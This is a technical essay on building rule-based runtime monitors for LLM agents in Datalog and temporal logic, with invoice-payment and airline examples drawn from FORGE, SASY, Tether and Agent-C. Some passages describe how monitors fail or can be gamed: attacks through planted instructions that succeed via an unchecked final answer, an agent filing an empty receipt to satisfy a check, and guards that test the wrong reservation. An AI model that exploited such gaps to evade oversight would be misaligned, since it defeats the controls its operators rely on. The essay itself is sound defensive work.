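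The event calculus, a logic for describing how events change what is true, uses the same between-events pattern. In the version that Mantenoglou translates into temporal Datalog, one status can turn into another after d steps unless something ends the first status strictly between the start and end of that interval. The rule places its conclusion at the end of the interval, when the record already covers everything inside it.

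A rule writer can also carry the status of an invoice forward from event to event. Mantenoglou's example is a device that becomes safe after a repair and stays safe until a warning. For P3, the rules look like this:

```
standing(T, X)   :- approve(S, X), T = S + 1, event(T).
standing(T, X)   :- standing(S, X), not revoke(S, X), T = S + 1, event(T).
violation(T, X)  :- pay(T, X), not standing(T, X).
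```

The fact event(T) exists for every event in the record. Without event(T) as a condition, the engine would keep deriving facts about events that have not happened. On the invoice run, A has a standing approval from event 3 to event 7, and B has one from event 7. The engine again reports only payment 4.

### Replacing a missing fact with a recorded one

Another way to avoid waiting for an approval that may still come is to look for an explicit refusal:

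```
% before
violation(X)     :- pay(I, X), not approved(X).

% after
violation(I, X)  :- pay(I, X), refuse(J, X), J < I.
```

The new rule contains no "not", so its violations are final. Payment 4 in the invoice run goes through without an approval, but the run doesn't violate the new rule because the manager never refused an invoice. The rule catches an agent that pays against a manager's decision, but not one that pays without waiting for a decision.

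It also works only if the approval system records refusals. In FORGE's rule about sharing project data with a client, neither a vice-president's refusal nor a failure to answer leaves a trace in the record. That is enough for blocking, because the data should stay inside the company in both cases. An incident log should probably treat ignoring a refusal as more serious than acting too early, which would require the approval tool to write a refusal event.

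Sometimes the record already contains the negative fact. The *Policy Walkthrough* for SASY, the software project through which Palumbo and colleagues distribute FORGE, translates a short airline policy into Datalog. Under that policy, customers without travel insurance may not cancel a reservation unless they are gold members. When the agent looks up a reservation, the result has an insurance field containing "yes" or "no", and the rule tests for a recorded "no" instead of a missing "yes".

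But before the agent has looked anything up, the record contains neither value, and the rule would allow the cancellation. SASY therefore adds a guard that denies a cancellation if there is no lookup result. The guard needs a "not", so the recorded "no" replaces only part of the negation.

### What the rewrites change in the policy

The rewritten rules disagree with the originals even about the finished run:

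| Policy | Original, after event 8 | Rewritten, after event 8 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | No violation | Payment 4 of B |
| P3 | Invoice A | Payment 4 of B |
| P1 with refusals | No violation | No violation |

The original version of P3 allows invoice B because of the late approval and flags invoice A as a violation because of the late revocation. The rewritten version gives the opposite verdict on both invoices.

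Rewritten P1 no longer excuses a late approval. If the company wants late approvals to count, no rewrite in any rule language can make the violation final at event 4, because the manager might still approve B.

The policy owner therefore has to choose between getting a final verdict early and letting a missing approval be supplied later. An engineer who adds "J < I" to stop a flickering alert makes this choice for the owner, perhaps without noticing.

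For P3, the owner also has to decide what a revocation means. If the manager revokes an approval because the budget has run out, payments made before the revocation are probably fine. If the manager has discovered that the invoice is fraudulent, somebody should look at the earlier payment as well. A separate rule can report that case when it arises:

```
revoked_after_payment(K, X)  :- pay(I, X), revoke(K, X), I < K.
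late_approval(J, X)          :- pay(I, X), approve(J, X), I < J,
                                not approved_before(X, I).
```

Both rules are past-bounded because they attach their results to the later of the two events. On the invoice run, they add revoked_after_payment(7, A) and late_approval(6, B) to the log. An accountant who accepts late approvals can then see that the manager approved B two events after the payment, and the monitor does not have to delete the original entry.

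### Bags on a flight booking

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. One rule for the airline agent prevents it from adding checked bags that the customer has not asked for. In the notation used here, with N for the number of bags:

```
deny(I) :- book(I, N), N > 0, not user_requested_bags().
```

FORGE writes the last condition as "not UserRequestedBags()". The condition has no arguments, so by the reviewer's checks the rule is not past-bounded. The rule is still stable in FORGE, because the engine evaluates it when the agent requests the booking and uses only events that the request depends on, which supplies the missing bound. If an auditor loaded the whole conversation into an ordinary Datalog engine and ran the same line, a customer's request for bags *after* the booking would clear the agent. In an audit, the condition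 should therefore read "requested before event I".

The empty brackets cause a different problem. If a customer books two trips and asks for a bag on only one, the rule as printed accepts that request for both. Palumbo and colleagues point out the same limitation in the airline rule on confirmations: a customer's "yes" counts wherever it occurs in the relevant history, and the rule does not tie it to a particular reservation. Under their stricter policy for a retail agent, an earlier confirmation carries over only if the agent's proposal matched the action and concerned the same order.

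Tying a bag request to a booking would take more work than adding a variable, because a customer's message has no booking number and a new booking does not have one yet. The rule is still useful, since 22 of the 93 tool calls that FORGE blocked in the airline trials involved bags that nobody had requested.

### Scans before a push

The coding agent from the first section may publish its changes with the command "git push" only if a passing security scan covers every recent edit. Datalog has no "for every", so the policy expresses the requirement as "no edit lacks a passing scan", which takes two negations. Only one of them appears in the code, in the rule that finds uncovered edits. The other comes from FORGE, which lets the push through only if the engine does not derive a denial.

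The main rule in FORGE's policy for the drug database lists the conditions for allowing a query and contains no "not". But the monitor blocks a query when the engine cannot derive permission, so the decision to block still depends on a missing fact. A reviewer who counts negations should include this hidden one.

With numbered events, a version of the scan rule that is safe for an incident log looks like this:

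```
covered(P, E)    :- push(P), edit(E), passed_scan(S), E < S, S < P.
violation(P, E)  :- push(P), edit(E), E < P, not covered(P, E).
```

The engine now reports a violation only if the agent pushes while an edit is still unscanned, and a scan after the push does not remove the violation. This solves the problem from the first section, where the log got an entry for every new edit.

FORGE uses dependencies instead of the comparisons. The scan must depend on the edit, and the push must depend on the scan, so an agent cannot satisfy the rule by scanning first and editing afterwards. Dependencies also work for runs with several agents, where numbering is not enough. The proof above still holds because FORGE records an event's dependencies when it records the event, and later events do not change them.

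Another FORGE rule adds up the sizes of all edits that no passing scan covers and blocks further edits once the total exceeds 1,000 lines. The total falls when a scan passes, so the verdict "a scan is overdue" can change during the run. Rewriting it as "a scan was overdue when the agent requested this edit" makes it final.

### A guard that does not name the reservation

In the same notation, SASY's guard on cancellations is:

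```
deny(I) :- cancel(I, R), not lookup_result("insurance", _).
```

R, the reservation that the agent wants to cancel, does not occur in the negated condition. In the published code, that condition names the lookup tool and the field but uses a wildcard for the value, so a lookup of any reservation satisfies it.

Suppose a customer who is not a gold member has two reservations, R1 with insurance and R2 without. The agent looks up R1 and then tries to cancel R2. The guard does not block the cancellation, because the record contains an insurance value. The rule against cancelling without insurance applies only if the record contains a "no", and it contains only the "yes" from R1. Since SASY's policy allows every action that no rule denies, the agent cancels R2. The mix-up can also hurt the customer, because if the agent has looked up both reservations, the "no" from R2 blocks the cancellation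 of R1.

SASY's *Confidence Report (experimental)* describes automatic checks on a translation of this policy. The engine's results matched the specification in all 25 test scenarios, and a separate check of the guards found no fault. The scenarios vary the action, the membership level, the insurance and the cabin, so none of them contains two reservations. The guard in that translation has a second negated condition, for gold membership, but it does not mention the reservation either.

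SASY's developers did find a closely related mistake in their own tests. For SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a language model translated a larger airline policy into Datalog ten times. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a basic-economy reservation after the agent has seen an unrelated business-class reservation, which the airline would let the customer cancel. Nine of the ten translations applied that permission to the basic-economy reservation. A policy the developers had tuned by hand passed all five trials of the task.

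A corrected guard names both the reservation and the time:

```
looked_up(I, R)  :- cancel(I, R), lookup(J, R), J < I.
deny(I)          :- cancel(I, R), not looked_up(I, R).
```

SASY's original guard gives a final verdict on each attempted cancellation, but it tests the wrong condition. When a helper predicate appears under a "not", the variables it drops are worth checking, because a missing event number can make the verdict change later, while a missing reservation or invoice number can make it wrong from the start. If the agent can also change a reservation between the lookup and the cancellation, the guard needs the between-events pattern too, so that an outdated lookup does not count.

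### When "not" has to stay

A team cannot always remove every "not" from its policy, even though rules without "not" are easy to review because their violations are always final. In rewritten P1, for example, adding approve(2, B) to the record afterwards would remove the violation at event 4, although this cannot happen while events arrive in order. Adding facts never removes a result from a program without "not", so no such program can match rewritten P1 on every set of facts.

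(On a proper trace, a program could avoid "not" by going through the events before the payment one at a time and checking that each is something other than an approval of B. It would be longer and no more stable.)

A rule may need its "not" even if adding facts never removes a violation. Ketsman and Koch (2020) prove in *Datalog with Negation and Monotonicity* that some monotone queries can be written in Datalog with "not" but cannot be written without it. This is true even if the program negates only recorded relations and both versions may use "≠".

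Ketsman and Koch's example is a version of the perfect matching problem, which is to decide whether all the points of a network can be paired off along its connections, with each point in exactly one pair. The problem has an efficient algorithm, and Datalog with "not" can express it if the input lists the points in order. To keep the query monotone, they defined it to return "yes" whenever added facts make the list inconsistent. A program for this query without "not" would translate into fairly small logic circuits made only of AND and OR gates. Alexander Razborov proved in 1985 that such circuits for perfect matching must be very large, so no such program can exist.

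Few agent policies contain anything like perfect matching, and Ketsman and Koch also identify cases in which a monotone rule always has a version without "not". In two of these cases, the program applies "not" only to recorded relations. It must also either avoid "≠" or never need more than some fixed number of missing facts to derive a result. Every program without recursion that applies "not" only to recorded relations meets the second of these conditions. However, no algorithm can determine in general whether a rule is monotone, even when "not" applies only to recorded relations.

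They therefore propose a procedure that does not require the answer. It removes some of the negated conditions on one level of the program and tests whether the results stay the same. An exact test is impossible, so the procedure uses a stricter one that sometimes rejects a harmless removal but never accepts a harmful one. The frozen-supplier rule from the section on verdicts shows how this can help:

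```
% before
violation(X) :- pay(I, X), frozen(X), not approved(X).
violation(X) :- pay(I, X), frozen(X), approved(X).

% after
violation(X) :- pay(I, X), frozen(X).
```

Removing "not approved(X)" from the first line adds no violations, because the second line already covers approved invoices. The engineer can then delete the second line as redundant. Violations were already final under the original rule, but the negation count did not show this until the rule was rewritten. P1 correctly fails the test, because removing its negated condition would turn every payment into a violation.

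The procedure needs exponential memory in the worst case, or polynomial memory if the number of arguments per predicate is limited. Ketsman and Koch do not guarantee how much negation it removes, and they leave experiments on real programs to others. For short policies, an engineer may find such simplifications faster by reading the rules.

### Carrying the history as a state

Instead of searching the record at every action, a monitor can keep a summary of it and update the summary after each event. For P3, the summary is a set of invoices with a standing approval:

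```
start:       standing := {}
approve X:   add X to standing
revoke X:    remove X from standing
pay X:       allow if X is in standing, otherwise deny
```

The set is {A} when the agent requests payment 3, so the monitor allows it. At event 4 the set is still {A}, so the monitor denies the payment of B. The check uses only the current set and the requested action, so the engineer cannot refer to a later event by accident.

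*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to agents that run shell commands. Its monitor executes each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes what the command does, and translates that into abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". It keeps the changes only if the policy allows all of these actions. The state consists of the agent's privilege level, a label for the most sensitive data the agent has seen, and labels for files and network addresses.

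In the main example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and denies the second because the copy changed the report's label from "public" to "sensitive". If the agent passes the inventory through several temporary files, each copy is also labeled "sensitive", so the policy needs no extra rules for the intermediate steps.

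Denied actions leave Tether's state unchanged. A Datalog monitor needs the same precaution. If it blocks the payment of B, it should record a request rather than a fact such as pay(4, B). Otherwise, a rule against paying twice would count a payment that never took place.

A policy written this way also allows proofs about every possible run. Sistla and colleagues write their policies in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The user describes a bad state, such as one where secret data has entered the agent's working memory. The proof shows that the starting state is not bad and that no allowed action leads from an acceptable state to a bad one. By induction, no sequence of allowed actions, however long, reaches a bad state. A language model drafts the proof and Lean checks it. If the policy has a hole, the model searches for a sequence of actions that exposes it.

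With this method, Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties for a policy of 24 rules. One is that secret data never enters the agent's working memory if the agent starts without any. Another is that the agent cannot raise its privileges after seeing sensitive or untrusted data.

These proofs complement the one for past-bounded rules, which shows that a verdict will not change but not that the rule expresses what its owner wanted. We could prove that the verdicts of SASY's guard will not change, but a proof that the agent never cancels a reservation without first looking up *that* reservation would fail. In the counterexample, the agent looks up R1 and then cancels R2.

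Lean's guarantee covers only the abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues use randomly generated test cases to check the translation from what a command does into those actions. The summary can also be too coarse. In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model, but it also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. In 17 of these, the agent had run a command, such as a search of the whole disk, that opened confidential files. Tether treated those files as read and restricted the agent's later actions.

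Tether enforces only safety rules, so it cannot require that something happen later. None of the rewrites helps with P2 either, because an agent cannot file the receipt for a payment before making the payment.

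## Handling duties that must be met later

The agent can only file P2's receipt after the payment, so a rule that checked for the receipt at the time of payment would report every payment as a violation. For any duty that must be met later, the rule writer has to choose a later event at which to give the verdict.

The same helper predicate works for every choice:

```
filed_by(T, I, X)  :- pay(I, X), event(T), receipt(J, X), I < J, J <= T.
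```

The predicate `filed_by(T, I, X)` holds if somebody has filed a receipt for payment I by event T. Unlike the original P2, it does not count a receipt dated before the payment. No event number in its body is higher than T, so the condition `not filed_by(T, I, X)` cannot change after event T. The options differ in when the monitor applies that condition.

| When the monitor checks | Result for B | Main cost |
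|---|---|---|
| At a deadline, three events after the payment | Final violation at event 7 | A receipt at event 8 would be too late |
| At a closing event, here the end of the run | Final violation at event 8 | Somebody must guarantee that no receipt will follow |
| When the agent asks to finish | The agent must file the receipt first | The run can get stuck |
| After every event | Pending from event 4 | The list alone never gives a final violation |

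### Deadlines

With a limit of three events, the rule is:

```
violation(T, I, X)  :- pay(I, X), event(T), T = I + 3,
                       not filed_by(T, I, X).
```

The agent paid A at event 3, so the engine checks A at event 6 and finds the receipt from event 5. It checks B at event 7, finds no receipt and derives violation(7, 4, B). A receipt at event 8 would not remove this violation. The condition event(T) stops the engine from checking too early. The earlier rule about a receipt in the very next event lacked this condition.

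Adding a deadline changes the policy, because P2 accepts a receipt at any time before the run ends. Counting events is also a crude way to measure time. Two of the three events that B's deadline allowed were decisions by the manager, which the agent couldn't control. The rule also misses payments made shortly before a run ends. If the agent pays an invoice at event 7 and the run ends at event 8, there is no event 10 at which to check. The policy's owner has to decide whether to excuse such a payment or check it when the run ends.

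An accounting department is more likely to want a receipt within an hour than within three events. Each event then needs a clock time, and the monitor needs a way to detect that the hour is over. Suppose the agent pays B at 14:00 and then hangs. A monitor that evaluates its rules only when an event arrives won't report the missing receipt at 15:00. It will report it at the next event, which may not come until the following morning. To avoid this delay, the monitor or a scheduler should add events to the record that carry only the current time. The first of these time signals after 15:00 settles the verdict. If the team also uses limits measured in events, it should leave the signals out of the count, or three of them could use up B's deadline.

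Metric first-order temporal logic has time limits built in. It combines temporal operators with variables for data and attaches an interval to each operator:

```
pay(x)  →  eventually[0, 60 minutes] receipt(x)
```

MonPoly, a monitor for this logic from ETH Zurich, withholds the verdict on each payment until the window has passed. For a payment at 14:00, it waits for an entry dated later than 15:00, because an entry dated exactly 15:00 could be followed by another with the same time. It then reports any violation with the payment's timestamp. The Datalog rule above attaches the verdict to the deadline instead, but in both cases the verdict is final when it appears. MonPoly requires an upper limit on every operator that refers to the future, since without one it might have to wait forever.

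FORGE has no time operators yet. Palumbo and colleagues list operators in the style of this logic as a future extension, so that policy authors could state time-bounded duties without tracking timestamps themselves.

### How many steps are enough?

In the receipt rule, the waiting time is visible in the interval. It is harder to see when several rules refer to each other across time steps. Ronca and colleagues call the task of checking a proposed waiting time the delay problem. A number d is a valid delay for a query Q if

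```
Q(D, t_in − d) = Q(D ∪ U, t_in − d)    for every t_in, D and U
```

where D is again a history up to time t_in and U is any set of later facts. The definitive time point problem from the section on finding unstable rules concerns one given history. A valid delay works for every history, so a team can determine it before the first run. At each step, the monitor then reports the answers for d steps ago.

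In the wind-turbine example, the query for shutdowns has a delay of 0, because a shutdown depends only on readings up to that moment. The query for malfunctions has a delay of 2, because the rules backdate malfunctions by two steps. P2 with a limit of three events has a delay of 3, if each event counts as one step. P2 without a limit has no valid delay, because the receipt can still come after any fixed delay has passed.

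To test a delay of d steps, Ronca and colleagues compare the query with a version that ignores facts more than d steps after the time in question. The delay is valid exactly if the restricted version never loses an answer. No algorithm can decide this for all recursive rules, because such an algorithm could also decide whether one Datalog program always returns every answer that another does. For nonrecursive rules that use a single time variable and no constants, the problem is co-NEXP-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time method. The difficulty grows with the size of the rules, not the length of the record, and the team has to solve the problem only once.

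A team that can accept a longer wait can use the earlier bound, the number of rules times the largest time shift, instead of the smallest delay. That bound is always enough for the same class of rules. Ronca and colleagues' language has no "not", but the bound also holds for nonrecursive rules with "not", because facts further away in time than the bound cannot affect the answer.

Even the smallest delay can postpone verdicts that are already certain. For example, A's receipt arrives at event 5, but a monitor with a fixed delay of 3 does not report payment 3 as clean until event 6.

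### Closing events

A closing event announces that no more facts of a certain kind will come. If the accounting software closes each invoice when work on it is finished, the monitor can check for the receipt at that moment:

```
violation(T, I, X)  :- pay(I, X), close(T, X), I < T,
                       not filed_by(T, I, X).
```

The invoice run has only one closing event, the end of the run. The engine derives violation(8, 4, B) when end(T) replaces close(T, X).

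Later events can't change the fact that B had no receipt by event 8. But P2 is about whether B ever gets one, and that is settled only if the closing event guarantees that nobody can file a receipt after event 8.

*Blazes* (Alvaro, Conway and colleagues, 2013) uses such guarantees in programs that run on several machines and receive messages in an unpredictable order. In one example, ad servers send click records to reporting servers. A list of ads with more than 1,000 clicks is safe to publish early, because further clicks never remove an ad from it. A list of ads with fewer than 100 clicks has the same problem as P2, since the next click can make an entry wrong.

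The reporting server cannot wait for all the clicks, because the stream never ends. But an ad server can *seal* part of the stream, such as one advertising campaign, by inserting a *punctuation*, which guarantees that it will send no more records for that part. Once the reporting server has every click for a sealed campaign, it can publish that campaign's result while others are still running. Alvaro and colleagues compare this to stratified evaluation, but a seal also guarantees that no further facts will come.

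A seal must cover all the data that the query or rule depends on. A seal on one campaign is enough to find the ads with few clicks in that campaign, but not the ads with few clicks across all campaigns. Similarly, closing invoice B settles P2 for B, but a rule about all of a supplier's invoices needs a closing event for the supplier.

Small units also reduce waiting. Alvaro and colleagues describe a program that counts words in numbered batches of tweets. The batches are independent, so the program does not have to process them in a fixed order, and dropping that requirement increased throughput up to threefold. Likewise, if each invoice has its own closing event, a monitor can give a verdict on invoice B while the agent is still working on invoice C.

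A punctuation covers only messages from the server that sends it. If both the agent and a clerk can file receipts, closing B requires a guarantee that neither will file another receipt for B. The agent's statement that it has finished with B doesn't guarantee this even for the agent, because its plan may change or it may follow an instruction planted in a document. The closing event should come from the software that controls the receipt tool, and that software should reject any later receipt for B.

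If the run crashes, its duties stay open. The surrounding software then records an end event, which counts as a closing event only if nobody can resume the run, because an agent that an operator restarts from the point of the crash may still file B's receipt. The team can postpone the closing event until it has given up on the run. The team can also add a separate rule that reports any run that stops while a receipt is missing, and that rule's verdict is final at the crash.

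Even after a reliable closing event, a receipt filed in time may not have reached the monitor yet. The next section covers this problem.

### A condition on finishing

When a violation becomes final at a deadline or a closing event, it is too late for the agent to comply. A monitor that can block actions can intervene earlier by treating the end of the run as a candidate action:

```
deny(T)  :- pay(I, X), finish(T), I < T, not filed_by(T, I, X).
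```

At event 8 the agent asks to finish, and the monitor denies the request because B has no receipt. The agent can then file the receipt at event 9 and ask again at event 10, when the monitor lets it finish. The duty is now a precondition for finishing, and the rule is past-bounded. The monitor must record event 8 only as a request, as it does with a blocked payment.

Some evidence suggests that agents can recover from a denial. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with customer-service agents. On tasks where the monitor blocked at least one action, the airline agent's success rate was 31.1 percentage points higher than on the same tasks without the monitor, and the retail agent's was 8.3 points higher. The monitor denied only individual tool calls in these cases, so the tests do not show how agents react when a monitor refuses to let them finish.

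The monitor also has to control every way a run can end. Many agents have no tool for finishing, and the run ends when the model answers in plain text instead of making another tool call. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions. FORGE did not check the agent's final answer in that test, and the few attacks that still had an effect worked through that answer. To enforce P2 at the end of a run, the monitor would have to hold back the final answer until the agent has filed all receipts.

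Blocking the end of a run does not guarantee that the agent files the receipt. If the receipt tool is broken, the agent may keep asking to finish until it uses up its budget, so the run needs another way to end, such as handing the unfiled receipts to a person. The agent might also file an empty receipt to pass the check, since the rule tests only whether a receipt exists. A crash bypasses the check, so a team also needs a rule for runs that stop unexpectedly.

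### How Agent-C handles "After"

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a monitor with a rule type for duties. Their example requires an agent that has opened a file to close it later. In the same notation, P2 would be:

```
After(pay(invoice = x), True, file_receipt(invoice = y), x == y)
```

Agent-C translates this into first-order logic. For every call to "pay", there must be a later call to "file_receipt" for the same invoice. Before each tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and uses a solver to check whether some continuation would satisfy all the rules. The payment of B passes this check at event 4 because a receipt can still follow.

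The solver checks all rules together, so it can also detect a duty that the agent could never fulfil. If another rule prohibited receipts for B, no continuation could satisfy both rules once the agent had paid, so Agent-C would block the payment.

When the model answers with text instead of a tool call, Agent-C adds a closing event called End_safe, after which no tool call can follow, and runs the solver again. If B's receipt is missing, no continuation can satisfy the rule, so Agent-C ends the run with a different event, End_error, and the agent can no longer file the receipt. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run ending with End_safe complies with the rules, but the proof does not cover runs that end with End_error. Agent-C already lets the model try again after a rejected tool call, so letting it try again after a rejected attempt to finish would probably take only a small change.

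An "After" rule can refer to the arguments of the later call but not to its result, so the duty counts as fulfilled even if the agent calls "file_receipt" for B and the tool returns an error. A Datalog monitor avoids this if it creates a receipt fact only when the tool reports success.

Under Agent-C, all five models complied with the policies in every run of the customer-service tests. But the policy rules that Kamath and colleagues print are preconditions, such as identifying a customer before looking up an order, so the results provide little evidence about duties that must be met later.

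### A list of open duties

If a team does not want to set a deadline or hold up the end of a run, the monitor can list the duties that are still open:

```
open(T, I, X)  :- pay(I, X), event(T), I <= T, not filed_by(T, I, X).
```

After event 4, the list contains payments 3 and 4, and from event 5 it contains only payment 4. The original P2 reported these same invoices as violations, but calling them "open" does not suggest that the outcome is certain. Each payment's number shows how long its duty has been open, so an accountant can start with the oldest. The list is useful only if somebody acts on it, and on an endless run it can keep growing.

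Each entry can also show what would settle it. *Hypothetical answers to continuous queries over data streams* (Cruz-Filipe, Gaspar and Nunes, 2019) presents a method for this, because users of continuous queries may otherwise learn nothing until the last relevant fact arrives. A *hypothetical answer* pairs a possible answer with a minimal set of future facts that would make it true. A *supported* answer also lists the recorded facts that already contribute to it. Without these supporting facts, a system that monitors turbines for overheating, for example, would have to list every turbine that might ever overheat.

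For P2 with a limit of three events, a payment is fulfilled if a receipt follows one, two or three steps later:

```
fulfilled(I, X)  :- pay(I, X), receipt(J, X), J = I + 1.
fulfilled(I, X)  :- pay(I, X), receipt(J, X), J = I + 2.
fulfilled(I, X)  :- pay(I, X), receipt(J, X), J = I + 3.
```

The payment is the matched part of each entry, and the receipt is the part still awaited:

| After event | Payment 3 of A | Payment 4 of B |
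|---|---|---|
| 3 | Awaits a receipt at 4, 5 or 6 | Not made yet |
| 4 | Awaits a receipt at 5 or 6 | Awaits a receipt at 5, 6 or 7 |
| 5 | Fulfilled | Awaits a receipt at 6 or 7 |
| 6 | Fulfilled | Awaits a receipt at 7 |
| 7 | Fulfilled | No possibility left |

The monitor computes the general patterns once, before the run. At each step, it starts new entries, moves arriving facts from "awaited" to "matched", and deletes entries whose awaited fact did not arrive on time. For rules with a single time variable, the time per step is polynomial in the number of patterns, entries and new facts. The monitor can delete entries even at a step when no facts arrive. In the turbine example, it rules out two possible malfunctions at time 3 because no reading arrives. A monitor that uses this method with clock times therefore also needs time signals.

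An entry can be reported as soon as it is certain, even if an earlier one is still undecided. When Ronca and colleagues' algorithm checks a history during the run, it releases answers in order of time, so it cannot report a definite malfunction at time 1 until it has decided whether there was one at time 0. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues' method reports the malfunction at time 1 immediately.

The method also gives useful results when no valid delay exists. In one example, a turbine has a manufacturing defect if it overheats at some time and fails to send a reading at another. Once the turbine has overheated, the monitor can show that the only remaining condition is a missed reading, although nobody knows when or whether that will happen. Without a deadline, the entry for B would similarly show that payment 4 has been matched and that a receipt is awaited at any later time.

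Negation needs more care. Suppose the query is for violations:

```
violation(I, X)  :- pay(I, X), not fulfilled(I, X).
```

An ordinary Datalog engine would report B at event 4. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues instead keep a separate list of possible answers for the negated predicate, and use it to decide what happens to the possible violation:

| Entries for fulfilled(I, X) | Possible violation |
|---|---|
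| At least one still awaits a receipt | Stays pending |
| One has everything it needs | The monitor deletes it |
| None left | Becomes final |

The possible violation for A disappears at event 5, when the receipt arrives. The one for B stays pending until event 7 and then becomes final. The monitor still derives "not fulfilled" from a failed proof, but only once no later fact could make the proof succeed. In general, negation can make the time per step exponential. The time stays polynomial if the program is stratified when we treat each predicate at each time step as a separate predicate.

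The rule writer should include the payment in the helper rules for "fulfilled", because the algorithm as printed searches only for entries that already have some evidence in the record. If the helper tested only for a receipt in the next three steps, such an entry would have no evidence at event 4. The algorithm would then find no way to fulfil the duty and would report B immediately, which is the premature violation the method should prevent.

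## Handling events that arrive late or are never recorded

The proof that past-bounded verdicts are final assumed that the record contains every relevant event up to the moment of the verdict. In practice, an event may reach the monitor after events that happened later, or may never reach it. In both cases, "not approved" can hold in the record even though a manager approved the invoice.

### An approval that arrives after the payment

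In a variant of the invoice run, the manager approves B before the agent pays it, so the approval is event 4 and the payment is event 5. The approval system and the payment tool run on different machines, and the report of the payment reaches the monitor first. The outcome depends on what assigns the event numbers.

If the monitor numbers events as they arrive, it stores pay(4, B) and approve(5, B). Rewritten P1 reports the payment as a violation, and no later event removes it. The verdict is final and wrong. If the numbers come from the source, the monitor stores pay(5, B) first and approve(4, B) second:

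```
received 1, 2, 3, 5:       violation(5, B)
received 1, 2, 3, 5, 4:    no violation
```

This time the monitor reaches the right answer, but it has withdrawn a violation under a rule that was supposed to prevent withdrawals.

Numbering events at the source lets the monitor detect that event 4 is missing and withhold its verdict. But consecutive numbers require all the machines to share one counter, so each machine has to wait for its next number. Timestamps don't need a shared counter, but they leave no visible gap when an event is missing, and two clocks can differ by more than the time between the approval and the payment.

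### Why "not" forces a program to wait

The CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", identifies which programs have to wait. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) states that a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that added facts never remove a result. An implementation is consistent if its output is the same in whatever order and batches the messages arrive. Coordination means, roughly, messages that machines exchange only to make sure that nothing is missing.

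Two database tasks in which several machines each hold part of a graph show the difference. In deadlock detection, an edge means that one transaction is waiting for another, and a cycle is a deadlock. A machine that has collected all the edges of a cycle can report the deadlock at once, because further edges can only reveal more deadlocks. In garbage collection, an edge is a reference from one object to another, and an object is garbage if no path leads to it from the program's root. A machine that finds no such path cannot delete the object yet, because another machine may hold the missing edge.

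The rule against paying twice resembles deadlock detection. If two monitors each receive part of the record, either can report a double payment as soon as it has both payments. Rewritten P1 resembles garbage collection. A late approval can reverse a violation verdict, just as a missing edge can make an apparently unreachable object reachable. Rewritten P1 lacks even domain-distinct monotonicity, so its verdicts were final only because events arrived in order.

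One direction of the proof is short. If every machine runs only monotonic queries, each message can only add results, so the machines reach the same output whatever order the messages arrive in, and they never need to wait. The other direction has to rule out every way of avoiding coordination. Ameloot and colleagues, who proved the theorem, consider all ways of distributing the input, including putting every fact on a single machine. If a program has to exchange messages even then, the messages supply no data that the result needs and only establish that the other machines have nothing to add. Non-monotonic programs need such messages. For example, a machine that holds the whole graph still has to exchange messages with the others before it deletes anything.

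A process can sometimes wait for late events without consulting every other process. In Hellerstein's example of an online shop, several servers receive a customer's changes to a shopping cart in different orders. If a server processes the checkout before some of the changes arrive, those changes are lost. The customer's browser therefore attaches a *manifest* to the checkout, which lists all the earlier changes. Each server delays the checkout until it has processed everything on the list, without consulting the other servers.

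### What the waiting has to achieve

The original theorem shows only that a non-monotonic program needs coordination somewhere. In *Complete CALM*, the 2026 paper with the three-voter example, Hellerstein works out what that coordination must do. The paper also extends the theorem from Datalog to any function between ordered sets, and to specifications that allow several outputs for one input, such as choosing a leader.

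A *commitment* is an irrevocable decision that rules out something that could otherwise still happen. An output needs no commitment if every output that is still possible extends it. In the variant run, when the monitor has received events 1, 2, 3 and 5, the final answer for the payment could still be "violation" or "no violation", depending on which events are still in transit. Reporting a final violation at this point is therefore a commitment. The system then needs a way to keep an earlier approval from counting if it arrives later.

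A monitor that uses a timeout still commits to a verdict before it knows whether more events will arrive. If it waits ten seconds for late approvals and then reports, it must count an approval that takes eleven seconds to arrive as too late, even if the manager signed on time. Hellerstein makes the same point about a database coordinator that cancels a transaction because one vote is slow to arrive.

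If the connection to the approval system fails, there is no known limit on how long the monitor must wait. Hellerstein proves that a system can keep all its permitted outputs both available and consistent during such a failure if and only if its specification satisfies a generalised form of monotonicity. The condition "no earlier approval" does not satisfy it, so a disconnected monitor must either withhold its verdict or risk having to contradict it later.

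The paper also helps decide which component should wait. Replicated databases often receive their commands from one agreed log. A copy of the database is not monotonic by itself, but it is monotonic on the inputs the log supplies, because a longer log only adds responses. The log should therefore handle all the coordination, and extra locks in the database would be unnecessary. A monitor can divide the work the same way. A violation of a past-bounded rule is never retracted if the rule receives the recorded events in order, so the component that orders the events can do all the waiting instead of the Datalog engine.

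A log can also fix the order of two commands when it doesn't need to, because they have the same effect in either order. Rewritten P1 gives the same result whether the receipt for A comes before or after the approval of B, so a shared counter for all events would make the machines wait unnecessarily.

### How FORGE waits for the events behind an action

FORGE avoids the shared counter by recording a graph of which events could have influenced which others. Edges lead from each event to the next one produced by the same component, from each message to whatever its recipient does after receiving it, and from each tool call to its result. If no path connects two events, FORGE treats them as concurrent.

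Suppose the agent reads the approval of B and then requests the payment. The graph has a path from the approval to the request, so the monitor must have the approval before it decides on the request. Palumbo and colleagues ensure this with sequence numbers. Code around each model call and tool call registers the new events and their edges before the call returns. A service stores the graph, numbers the updates in increasing order, and sends every update to a pool of workers. Each worker runs a Datalog engine on its own copy of the graph and records the highest number it has processed.

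If the approval enters the graph with update 41 and the agent's message requesting the payment with update 42, FORGE looks up that message and attaches the number 42 to the query. A worker that has only reached update 40 would find no approval and deny the payment if it evaluated the policy immediately. It therefore holds the query until it has processed updates 41 and 42, then adds the facts about the action and the user's identity and evaluates the policy. The number 42 serves the same purpose as the shopping cart's manifest, and a single number is enough because the updates form one ordered stream.

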